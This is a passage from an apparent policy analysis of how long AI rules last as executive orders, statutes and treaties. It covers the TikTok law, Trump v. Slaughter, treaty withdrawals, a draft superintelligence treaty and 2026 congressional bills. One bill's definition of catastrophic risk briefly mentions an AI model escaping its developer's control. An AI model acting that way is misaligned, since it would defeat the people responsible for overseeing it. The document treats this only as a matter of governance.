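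Two states have put into statute a good part of what Biden tried to do by order. Under the order, developers had to give the government their safety test results, while the state laws rely more on published plans and incident reports. The order's duties ended when Trump took office. To remove the state laws, he needs a court victory against each one or an act of Congress, and so far he has neither. The statutes have therefore outlasted the order, even though most federal AI policy was against them.

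Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which may weaken the states' position. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the election could lead to a federal standard. Developers would probably ask for pre-emption of state laws in return for supporting one. If Congress accepted that trade and a later administration declined to enforce the federal standard, companies could end up with no enforced duties. States would then need Congress to restore their powers, which would take the same 60 Senate votes that protect a good statute from repeal.

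### The TikTok law, upheld and then suspended

A statute also needs someone to enforce it. In April 2024, large majorities of both parties in Congress passed a law that required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business by 19 January 2025 or lose access to the American market. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok available risked penalties of up to $5,000 per user, a theoretical maximum of around $850 billion for its roughly 170 million American users.

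On 17 January the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. On 20 January Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. The law allowed the president to grant one extension of up to 90 days, but only after certifying to Congress that a sale was well under way, with binding agreements in place. Trump did not certify this. He signed four more orders over the following months, each extending the period without enforcement.

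The executive order defeated the statute in practice without changing its text, and nobody had an easy way to stop it. The Supreme Court has held since 1985 that judges should generally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, and members of the public struggle to show the personal injury needed to sue. Congress could have objected by holding hearings or cutting budgets, but its Republican leaders chose not to confront the president over a popular app.

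The TikTok law still had some force even when it wasn't being enforced. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores when the deadline passed and kept it out for more than three weeks after Trump's first order not to enforce the law. They restored it only after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would face no penalties. The companies evidently took seriously the risk that a later administration would try to collect, since an order not to enforce a law doesn't erase the violations.

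In January 2026, a year late, ByteDance completed a deal that gave a group of mostly American investors control of TikTok's business in the United States. ByteDance kept a stake of just under 20 percent, the level at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled. Critics doubt that the deal meets all the law's terms, because ByteDance still licenses its recommendation algorithm to the new company and the law restricts cooperation on the algorithm. The law let the president decide whether a sale qualified, and Trump decided that this one did.

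TikTok allows an unusually direct comparison between an executive order and a statute, because Trump first tried to ban the app by order in August 2020, using emergency economic powers. Federal judges blocked the ban before it took effect, partly because those powers don't extend to restricting personal communications and information. Biden revoked the order in June 2021, and TikTok's ownership did not change. The later statute survived in court and ended in a sale, though on the president's timetable and largely on his terms. ByteDance would have had little reason to sell without a law that a future president could enforce.

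An AI statute could meet the same treatment with less publicity. If a law required developers to submit test results and officials never asked for the missing ones, journalists would have no order to report. Neglect is common even when nobody opposes a rule. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of 45 requirements that earlier orders and legislation had placed on federal agencies' own work with AI. Using public records, the reviewers could verify implementation of fewer than 40 percent of them.

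### Why Congress can no longer easily shield a regulator

For most of the past century, Congress's standard way to guard against a president who might not want to enforce a law was to have a commission enforce it. The commissioners usually came from both parties and served fixed terms, and the president could remove them only "for cause", such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

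The court overruled that case on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without citing a permitted cause. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises part of it must answer to the president, who must be free to remove them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions without cause, although the ruling formally covers only the Federal Trade Commission. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that these commissions include ones that protect people from job discrimination and unsafe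 products, where Trump had also dismissed Democratic members.

An AI safety commission with real authority would almost certainly fall under the ruling. The court classed three powers as executive: issuing binding regulations for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them in federal court. A commission with none of these powers would struggle to regulate an AI developer.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court let Congress keep protecting the governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". An AI commission founded in 2027 would have no such history, even if Congress likened it to the Federal Reserve. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the rule.

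A body that only tests models or investigates accidents, and publishes its findings, might have a better claim to independence. The court described executive power as carrying out a mandate from Congress against private parties, and a body that can't compel or punish anyone arguably doesn't do that. This argument is untested. The justices declined to define the limits of executive power, and they overruled anything that remained of the 1935 decision. They also left open whether a president can directly dismiss lower-ranking officials appointed by a department head, which could matter for the director of a testing centre inside the Commerce Department.

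Congress can still write rules for how a commission works. The Congressional Research Service suggests two that might restrain a president:

- A quorum rule stops a commission from acting unless enough members are present. The Senate could then block a commission it distrusted by refusing to confirm new members.
- A supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority of members to agree. On a commission with three members from one party and two from the other, four votes would always include someone from the minority.

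Both work better against a president who wants to misuse a regulator than against one who wants it to do nothing. When Trump dismissed a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board fell below its quorum of three and could not decide cases for most of the year. After *Slaughter*, a president who disliked an AI commission could legally disable it in the same way. The supermajority rule would make it as hard for a later president's appointees to strengthen safety rules as for this president's appointees to weaken them.

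A commission created by statute would still be better protected than CAISI has been. The president could replace its members but could not abolish it, change its mission or hand its legal powers to the White House without Congress. Its regulations would stay in force until new members went through the full procedure for withdrawing them. If the statute required it to publish its test results, members who stopped publishing would be breaking the law, which officials were not doing when CAISI stopped.

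*Slaughter* also makes it riskier for Congress to give an agency broad power. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, observed that Congress may need a veto-proof majority to take power back from an agency, because presidents will rarely sign away authority they control. If Congress gave a commission the power to approve or block AI models, every later president would probably control that power through the threat of dismissal, including one who wanted to use it against a disfavoured company. States have more freedom, because the ruling rests on the federal Constitution's article on the presidency, which doesn't govern how states organise their executive branches. California or New York could still set up an AI regulator whose members the governor cannot dismiss at will, if the state's constitution allows it.

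## Treaties, how long they last and how states leave them

A statute can bind companies that operate or sell in one country, but it cannot stop another government from letting its own developers build dangerous systems at home. Preventing that requires agreements between governments. American treaties have lasted longer than the agreements that presidents make by easier routes, even though a president acting alone can usually withdraw from a treaty that 67 senators had to approve. Researchers disagree about why treaties last longer.

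### How long American agreements have lasted

Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, compared treaties with *executive agreements*, the American term for binding international agreements made without the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require. Executive agreements are different from executive orders. Most are based on a statute, and older counts suggest that presidents made only 5 or 6 percent of all agreements on their own authority. Congress occasionally votes on a finished text, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement, but much more often it has authorised the president in advance to make agreements on some subject.

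Nyarko's study covers 7,966 agreements that the United States made between 1982 and 2012, of which only 5 percent were treaties. Every year the State Department publishes *Treaties in Force*, a list of the agreements it considers binding, and a companion guide notes which entries have disappeared since the last edition. Nyarko counted an agreement as ended in the year it disappeared from the list. About a fifth of the agreements ended during the study, after 7.3 years on average.

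Nyarko used the same kind of survival model as Thrower's study of executive orders. The model controlled for the president who signed the agreement, its subject and the partner country. Some versions also controlled for divided government and the president's support in the Senate. In every version, treaties were less likely to end.

A treaty's risk of ending in any year was between a quarter and a third of an executive agreement's. The coefficient for treaties was −1.315 for agreements made when the president had weak support in the Senate and −1.171 for those made with strong support. These correspond to risk ratios of about 0.27 (e<sup>−1.315</sup>) and 0.31 (e<sup>−1.171</sup>).

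Nyarko estimated that a typical agreement made in 1982 had a 50 percent chance of having ended by 2012 if it was an executive agreement, and a 15 percent chance if it was a treaty. "Typical" here means a defence agreement with Mexico signed under Reagan, because those were the most common subject, partner and president in the data. But only about 1 percent of defence agreements were treaties, so the 15 percent is largely a projection from treaties on other subjects, such as extradition and taxation.

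Nyarko attributes the gap to the effort of winning two thirds of the Senate. A president who doesn't intend to keep a promise will probably choose an easier route, and foreign governments can tell the difference. If this is right, the gap should be wider when the Senate is less friendly to the president. It was slightly wider, but Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary because presidents throughout the period needed the other party's votes to pass any treaty.

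### Is a long-lasting agreement a strong one?

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko's study left out how long the parties meant an agreement to last, which is the most obvious influence on how long it lasts. For example, the United States and Taiwan made four agreements between 1957 and 1967 on supplying surplus American crops, each covering different products and quantities. Nyarko's method would count such an agreement as ended when a new one replaced it, although the two countries cooperated throughout.

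Koremenos checked this against a random sample of international agreements, 76 of which included the United States. The executive agreements among them were far more likely than the treaties to have an end date and to deal with subjects where conditions could change unpredictably.

A short agreement can demand more of its members than a permanent one. In 1962, governments agreed on export quotas to stabilise the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted room to do so. They could all sign because they would renegotiate the quotas when the agreement expired. Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent in the 1962 agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 one. By contrast, Koremenos argues, the United States accepted a permanent treaty against racial discrimination that arguably required much less change in its behaviour.

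Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, notes that the State Department's list doesn't record why an agreement disappeared. Either country may have withdrawn, or the two may have agreed on something better. The list also keeps treaties that a member is violating and "zombie pacts" that no longer matter to anyone. Swaine doubts the signalling explanation too. In two arms control cases that Nyarko cites as examples of foreign governments asking for a treaty, it was American senators who insisted on one.

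Despite these objections, Nyarko's result holds as a description. Treaties stayed on the list longer than executive agreements, even when the two covered similar subjects. But this doesn't show that a president could make a particular agreement last longer by sending it to the Senate. The study sorts agreements into only 38 subject groups, and a single group can contain both a three-year crop sale and a permanent arrangement. Foster's selection effect probably also contributes, since an agreement that can win 67 votes has wide support from the start.

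Cohen (2019) notes in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko* that agreements Congress approved after seeing the text may have lasted about as long as treaties, while those it had authorised in advance tended to end sooner. An agreement limiting AI development would probably need a new vote in Congress whichever route the president chose, so Nyarko's data give negotiators little reason to prefer a Senate treaty over a congressional-executive agreement.

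### How a country leaves

States normally leave a treaty by using its withdrawal clause. About 70 percent of the agreements in Koremenos's full sample have one, as Nyarko notes, and it usually sets a notice period. Without one, international law generally lets a state leave only if the parties meant to allow it, and then with a year's notice. When North Korea tried to leave the United Nations treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, the UN replied that it could not do so without the consent of every other party.

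Once an American president decides to leave a treaty, the State Department sends written notice to the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. The United States stays bound until the notice period ends, and the president can cancel the notice before then. In 2018 Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that national postal services charge one another. He cancelled the notice a year later, after the other members agreed to change the rates.

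| Agreement | How the United States joined | Notice required | How it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence treaty with Taiwan | Senate treaty | One year | Carter ended it in January 1980 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Senate treaty | Six months, with reasons | Bush left in June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Senate treaty | Six months, with reasons | Trump left in August 2019 |
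| Open Skies Treaty | Senate treaty | Six months | Trump left in November 2020 |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | President, without a vote in Congress | One year, but not in the first three years | Trump left in November 2020 and again in January 2026 |
| World Health Organization (WHO) constitution | Joint resolution of Congress | One year, with dues paid | Trump left in January 2026 |
| UN climate convention of 1992 | Senate treaty | One year | Trump ordered an exit in January 2026 |

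The ABM and INF treaties had no end date, and each allowed a member to leave only if "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. The country that wanted to leave decided for itself whether this condition was met. The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, arguing that the treaty stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. He did not accuse Russia of breaking it. The treaty ended six months later, and the next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by a separate treaty on reducing nuclear weapons.

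The Paris Agreement shows how much the timing of a withdrawal notice matters. No country could give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but he couldn't send the notice until November 2019. The exit took effect on 4 November 2020, the day after the election he lost to Biden, who rejoined the agreement within four months. In January 2025, with the three-year wait long past, Trump gave notice in his first week back in office, and the United States left a year later.

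The WHO case followed the same pattern. Trump gave a year's notice of withdrawal in July 2020, and Biden cancelled it on his first day in office, before it took effect. In 2025 Trump gave notice at the start of his term, so the year would end before a successor could cancel the withdrawal. A one-year notice period therefore gives a successor the chance to keep a country in a treaty only if the president gives notice in the last year of a term. A treaty would need a notice period of about four years to guarantee that voters had a say before every exit, and few governments would accept that.

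### What the United States left in 2025 and 2026

Under Trump, the United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026 and the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026. It is also due to leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, on 31 December 2026.

Trump's order of 7 January 2026 to leave 66 international organisations and agreements is the most important case for judging how long treaties last. Many were commissions and forums without a treaty of their own, but the list included the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate approved in 1992 without a recorded dissent. Leaving that convention requires a year's notice, so the exit could not have taken effect by early December 2026.

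A later president could rejoin the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, as Biden did. It is less certain that a president could rejoin the climate convention this way. Some lawyers think the Senate's 1992 consent still stands and would allow it, while others think a new two-thirds vote would be necessary. If a new vote is necessary, a president can take the United States out of the convention in a year, but rejoining would be nearly impossible with the current Senate. An AI treaty would face the same risk.

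The WHO exit also tested whether Congress can attach conditions to leaving. When Congress approved membership in 1948, it reserved the right for the United States to leave on a year's notice, provided that the country paid its dues in full for the current year. The WHO said that the United States still owed its dues for 2024 and 2025 when it left. Nobody was able or willing to enforce the condition, so it did not prevent the exit.

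### Whether Congress can stop a president from leaving

The Supreme Court had a chance in 1979 to settle whether a president can end a treaty alone. President Jimmy Carter had decided to recognise the government in Beijing and had given notice to end the defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed the consent of the Senate or of both chambers. A trial judge agreed with Goldwater, but an appeals court reversed the decision.

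The Supreme Court dismissed *Goldwater v. Carter* without deciding who was right. Four justices thought the question was political and that courts should stay out of it altogether. A fifth, Lewis Powell, thought courts could decide such a case, but only after Congress had formally opposed the president, which it had not done. Later presidents treated the outcome as permission to withdraw from treaties on their own. When 32 members of the House sued Bush over the ABM Treaty, a federal judge dismissed their case too.

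Powell's opinion left open the possibility that a statute could forbid withdrawal in advance. *Congressional and Supreme Court Restraints on Treaty Termination* (2023) cites an argument by the law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith about a bill to protect American membership of NATO. They accepted that a president can leave a treaty if Congress is silent, but thought this authority would be "much less certain if Congress were to bar such withdrawal". A ban would also make judges considerably more likely to rule on the question.

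In December 2019 Congress passed a law requiring 120 days' warning before any notice to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. Trump gave notice in May 2020 without waiting. The Justice Department's lawyers later concluded that the requirement was unconstitutional because it interfered with the president's control of diplomacy. The exit also proved hard to reverse. In 2021 the Air Force retired the aircraft it had used for the flights, and Biden decided not to rejoin.

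The NATO law is much stronger. Congress included it in the annual defence bill that Biden signed in December 2023, and one of its main sponsors was Marco Rubio, later Trump's Secretary of State. It has three main parts:

- The president may not suspend or end American membership without the approval of two thirds of the senators present, or an act of Congress.
- The government may not spend money on a withdrawal that lacks this approval.
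- The president must notify Congress at least 180 days before taking any such step.

If a president gave notice anyway, that would create the confrontation between the branches that Powell wanted to see. The outcome is hard to predict. The Justice Department's opinion on Open Skies suggests that the executive branch would call the law unconstitutional, and a court would first have to find that the plaintiff had the right to sue. But the ban on spending rests on Congress's clearest power, and the law would give other NATO members a reason to question whether the notice was valid.

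The law protects only membership in NATO. The alliance's treaty obliges each member to respond to an attack on another with "such action as it deems necessary", so a president could stay in the alliance and do very little. A similar law for an AI treaty could keep the United States formally in the treaty, but it couldn't make officials inspect data centres carefully or share what they found.

### Breaking a treaty while staying in it

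A country that breaks a treaty while remaining a member is still bound by it, but the other members may not find out for years, whereas an open withdrawal gives them time to prepare. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention when it took effect in 1975, then ran a huge secret germ weapons programme while a member. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted this in 1992. The convention had no inspections and remained formally in force throughout.

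A breach by one country can lead another to withdraw. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing such a missile, which Russia denied. After nearly five years of argument, Trump gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019, and the American military tested a missile of a formerly banned range within weeks of the exit. If the accusation was right, Russia had deprived the treaty of much of its practical effect years before the United States formally ended it.

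A state can also stop carrying out parts of a treaty without withdrawing from it. In February 2023 Russia said it was suspending its part in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It stopped inspections and exchanges of data but said it would keep to the numerical limits. The United States replied that the treaty gave Russia no right to do this. New START expired on 5 February 2026 because its text allowed only one extension, which the two countries had already used.

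Congress can put the United States in breach of a treaty without intending to withdraw from it. If a statute clearly conflicts with an earlier treaty, American courts apply the statute, but the country still has obligations to the other parties. An AI treaty overridden in this way could stay in force for decades and have little effect on companies.

### Why companies may not be bound until Congress acts

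A treaty can bind a government towards other countries without binding its companies. In Britain, a treaty has no direct effect in domestic law until Parliament passes a statute implementing it, and many American treaties also need an implementing law.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows that a treaty obligation can bind the United States under international law without being enforceable in its courts. The International Court of Justice had ruled that the United States must review the cases of 51 Mexican nationals, because American police had not told them of their right to contact their consulate. The Supreme Court agreed that this ruling created an international obligation, but held that American courts could not enforce it without a statute from Congress. It also held that President George W. Bush could not impose the obligation on Texas by memorandum, and Texas executed one of the men that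 August.

An AI treaty that restricted private developers would almost certainly need a statute. Under American law, only Congress can create federal crimes and fund inspectors, and a typical treaty would only oblige each government to make its companies comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a close precedent because it requires declarations and inspections at private chemical plants. The United States ratified it in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing statute until October 1998. For those eighteen months, the government owed other countries information it had no proper means of demanding from its own companies.

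The need for a statute makes a treaty slower to take effect, but the statute can then outlast American membership.

### The Council of Europe's convention

One binding international agreement on AI is already open to countries around the world. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign. A country that signs must also ratify the convention before it is committed to carrying it out.

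The convention requires its members to ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must assess and reduce the risks of these systems, tell people they are dealing with a machine where the context calls for it, and give them a way to complain if a system violates their rights. They must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The convention has no compute threshold and doesn't require anyone to test a model before release.

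The convention's duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the convention's rules or take "other appropriate measures". The convention doesn't cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also leaves out most research on systems not yet in use. The convention may therefore add nothing to the existing duties of a frontier model developer.

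The Council of Europe's AI convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. No signatory ratified it in the first year after it opened for signature. Once it is in force, a party can leave without giving a reason on about three months' notice, half what the ABM and INF treaties required. The short notice may not matter much, because a government that dislikes the convention can stay in and interpret its duties loosely.

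### A draft agreement that makes leaving costly

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a far stricter agreement. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans until it can be made safe. They published a full draft in November 2025 but accepted that the political will for it did not yet exist.

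The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which Biden's order required only a report. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Each country would also restrict research that makes AI more capable, and would pass whatever statutes it needed to punish violations, since the treaty could not bind researchers on its own.

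The agreement would last indefinitely. A country could leave if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk, the same condition as in the ABM and INF treaties, but it would have to give 12 months' notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days. During those 12 months the departing country would have to do two things that arms control treaties do not normally demand:

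- It would cooperate with inspectors until they could certify that it would be unable to develop or run dangerous AI after leaving.
- It would hand over its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making them, or permanently disable them.

After a state left, members could still take "protective actions" against it if it tried to build superintelligence. These range from cyberattacks on its AI projects to military strikes on data centres, which the draft treats as a last resort.

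These terms reverse the usual effect of withdrawal. Bush left the ABM Treaty so that the United States could build missile defences, and leaving freed it to do so. Under this draft, a country that left to build superintelligence would first have to give up the means of building it. A government with that aim would probably refuse, just as North Korea kept its nuclear facilities when it announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme.

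The terms could still serve as a warning. A country that gave notice and kept its chips would be in open breach, and the others would have up to a year to respond. That might be enough against a small country, but the threat is much less credible against the United States or China, because attacking either one's data centres could start a nuclear war.

Under American law, a president could probably give the 12 months' notice alone. But private companies own most of the chips, and seizing or destroying them would require authority from Congress and, under the Constitution, probably enormous compensation. Unless Congress had provided for this when it approved the agreement, the United States could leave legally and then be unable to meet the conditions for leaving.

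Scher and colleagues suggest technical alternatives that would depend less on a departing government's cooperation. Both countries could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing a licence. Governments could also place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them. Any of these would make the agreement harder to leave than legal wording could. But each would also let a rival cripple a country's AI industry during an unrelated crisis, so both militaries would resist.

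Breaches would be a danger even if no state left the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects, which need many researchers and specialised chips. They are less confident that agencies would notice a handful of people working on a different approach to AI with ordinary hardware. The draft treaty therefore includes inspections at short notice, interviews with researchers, and asylum for people who report violations.

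The rules for changing the agreement are unusually simple. An executive council, initially the United States and China, could amend it by consensus, so neither country could weaken it without the other's consent. A technical body could change the thresholds and definitions unless the council vetoed the changes, and all members would meet every three years to review how the agreement was working. These provisions should help the agreement keep up with technology. But most members would be bound by amendments they had no vote on, and American senators would probably object to a text that the president's representative could rewrite without them.

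Koremenos found that agreements on unpredictable subjects tend to have end dates. This raises a doubt about the indefinite term, since few subjects are less predictable than AI. But an end date also carries a risk, as New START showed when it expired and the two governments had no replacement ready. Even a short gap could be serious for a ban meant to prevent an irreversible disaster, so an indefinite term with regular reviews seems reasonable.

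### Singapore's proposal for a framework convention

On 26 September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that governments should consider "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention is a looser kind of treaty that sets out general principles and creates institutions, and members negotiate detailed duties later. The best-known example is the 1992 climate convention.

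Balakrishnan proposed an idea rather than a treaty text, so there are no terms on duration or withdrawal to assess. He said international safeguards should include rigorous testing before companies deploy AI systems, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also suggested an international body to set common technical standards, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the UN agency for telecommunications. Unlike Scher and colleagues, he thought it was too late to call for a halt, because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

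The climate convention suggests how such a treaty might last. Nearly every country joined it, and for three decades none left, probably because it required little of them. Binding targets came later, in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which the United States never ratified and Canada left in 2012 when it was going to miss its target. Countries could reject the binding targets and stay in the convention, so its institutions survived and governments had somewhere to negotiate the Paris Agreement.

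An AI framework convention could be durable for the same reason, and just as weak in its early years. Climate negotiators took more than two decades to get from the convention to the Paris Agreement, which is a long time for a technology that changes every few months. Trump's order of January 2026 shows that even a modest framework is vulnerable to withdrawal. A country that leaves the climate convention also leaves any protocol attached to it. If an AI convention copied that rule, a country could end both its general commitments and its specific safety duties with a single notice.

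## What each instrument costs in time and political support

Anyone choosing between an executive order, a statute and a treaty for an AI rule has to weigh how long each takes to make against how long it is likely to last. They may also have to compromise on the rule's content, because everyone whose consent it needs can ask for something in return.

### From proposal to binding effect

| Instrument | Proposal | Adoption | First binding effect on companies | Time taken |
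|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | July 2023 | October 2023 | Some compulsory reports by late January 2024 | 6 months |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | January 2025; a vetoed predecessor in February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months, or 23 from the predecessor |
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | May 2024 | February 2025 for banned uses, August 2025 for general-purpose models, December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems | From 3 years 9 months to 6 years 7 months |
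| Council of Europe AI convention | Talks from April 2022 | May 2024 | None by September 2025, when no signatory had ratified it | More than 3 years without effect |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | American draft in April 1984 | Open for signature in January 1993, in force in April 1997 | October 1998 in the United States, through a statute | 14 years 6 months |

Biden could issue his executive order on AI quickly because he needed no agreement from outside the executive branch. He made no concessions to his opponents, but he could not create new fines or a new budget.

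The twelve months it took to enact California's Senate Bill 53 don't include the time spent on an earlier bill that failed. In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut their models down. Both chambers passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, in which Wiener had replaced those three requirements with published safety plans and incident reports.

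The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, since it came nineteen months before ChatGPT's release. The European Parliament added them in 2023. That November, the French, German and Italian governments asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. The negotiators settled on light rules for most general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful. Parliament also gave up its demand for a complete ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, accepting exceptions such as searches for kidnap victims.

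The Council of Europe's convention needed consensus among a much larger group, which included the United States and other countries outside Europe. American negotiators wanted it to cover only public bodies, while the European Commission wanted it to cover companies too. The compromise was the clause that lets each government choose how to deal with private companies.

President Clinton sent the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers private companies as well as governments, to the Senate in November 1993. In September 1996 its supporters called off a vote they expected to lose. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, let it reach the floor only after Clinton agreed to fold independent foreign policy agencies into the State Department. The Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, with 28 conditions, one of which stops inspectors from sending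 chemical samples to laboratories outside the United States. Congress then let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. The American chemical industry had supported the treaty throughout, so a treaty that AI developers opposed would probably take more time and political support.

Arms control treaties can move faster. The United States and Russia negotiated New START, signed it and brought it into force in under two years, between 2009 and February 2011. But New START replaced an expiring treaty whose methods both sides knew, and it bound only the two governments. Even so, to win Republican votes, President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons.

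In the California, EU and Council of Europe cases, most of the concessions were on the duties that would have constrained developers most. A rule that needs many people's consent may come out weaker, so a supporter who compares instruments only by how long they last will overrate those that are slow to adopt.

### What Congress discussed in 2026

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by the November elections, though members of both parties had tried. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* for comment. It would suspend some state powers in return for federal duties on developers.

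A bipartisan draft AI bill would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate how companies deploy models and how people use them, and laws that apply to every industry would stay in force. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office confirmed that the draft would displace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

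In return, developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable risks that an AI model will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping the developer's control. Every six months, federally licensed outside auditors would check each company's plan and whether the company was following it. A company that refused could face a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation. The draft would also write CAISI into law and put its director in charge of licensing the auditors.

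Safety groups objected to the terms of the trade. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called pre-emption a "generational mistake" that would turn the existing floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to loss of control but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

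The dates in the draft give Carson's objection some support. The pre-emption would apply at once, but the first audits would not be due for a year, and the whole audit section would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The states would give up three years of authority for about two years of audits. The audit reports would also be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so the public might never see them. State attorneys general could sue to enforce the audit rules, but a federal lawsuit over the same violation would suspend theirs. An administration that wanted to protect a company could file a case and then not pursue it.

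The expiry date would, however, limit the damage from a weak or unenforced federal standard, because the states would regain their powers without a vote in Congress. Developers who wanted to keep a single national rule would have to bargain again in three years.

On 23 July the sponsors turned the section on advanced models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it. Developers' duties would vary with their size, and the very largest would have to retain licensed auditors. The bill starts from a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and lets officials adjust it by regulation, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026). The route was promising because four of the sponsors sit on one of the two committees responsible for the bill. But the House leadership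 controls which bills get a vote. Between the start of the summer and mid-September, 11 AI bills cleared committee and none reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described, on 14 September, a stronger draft that senators were negotiating. It would have given developers a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, and it too would have overridden state AI laws. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited Trump's continuing opposition to regulation as an obstacle.

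On 29 September, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, blocked a narrower bill. It would have given the government access to advanced models 45 days before their release, compared with up to 30 days under Trump's voluntary scheme. A bill can skip the Senate's usual debates and votes only if no senator objects, so a single senator can block the quickest route to a statute. The same day, six companies signed the White House accord, which needed no votes.

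The most ambitious bill came from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. They proposed to ban superintelligence, which they define as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) sets out the other main terms:

- Development of advanced AI would pause until Congress had created a Department of Artificial Intelligence and the department had issued safety rules.
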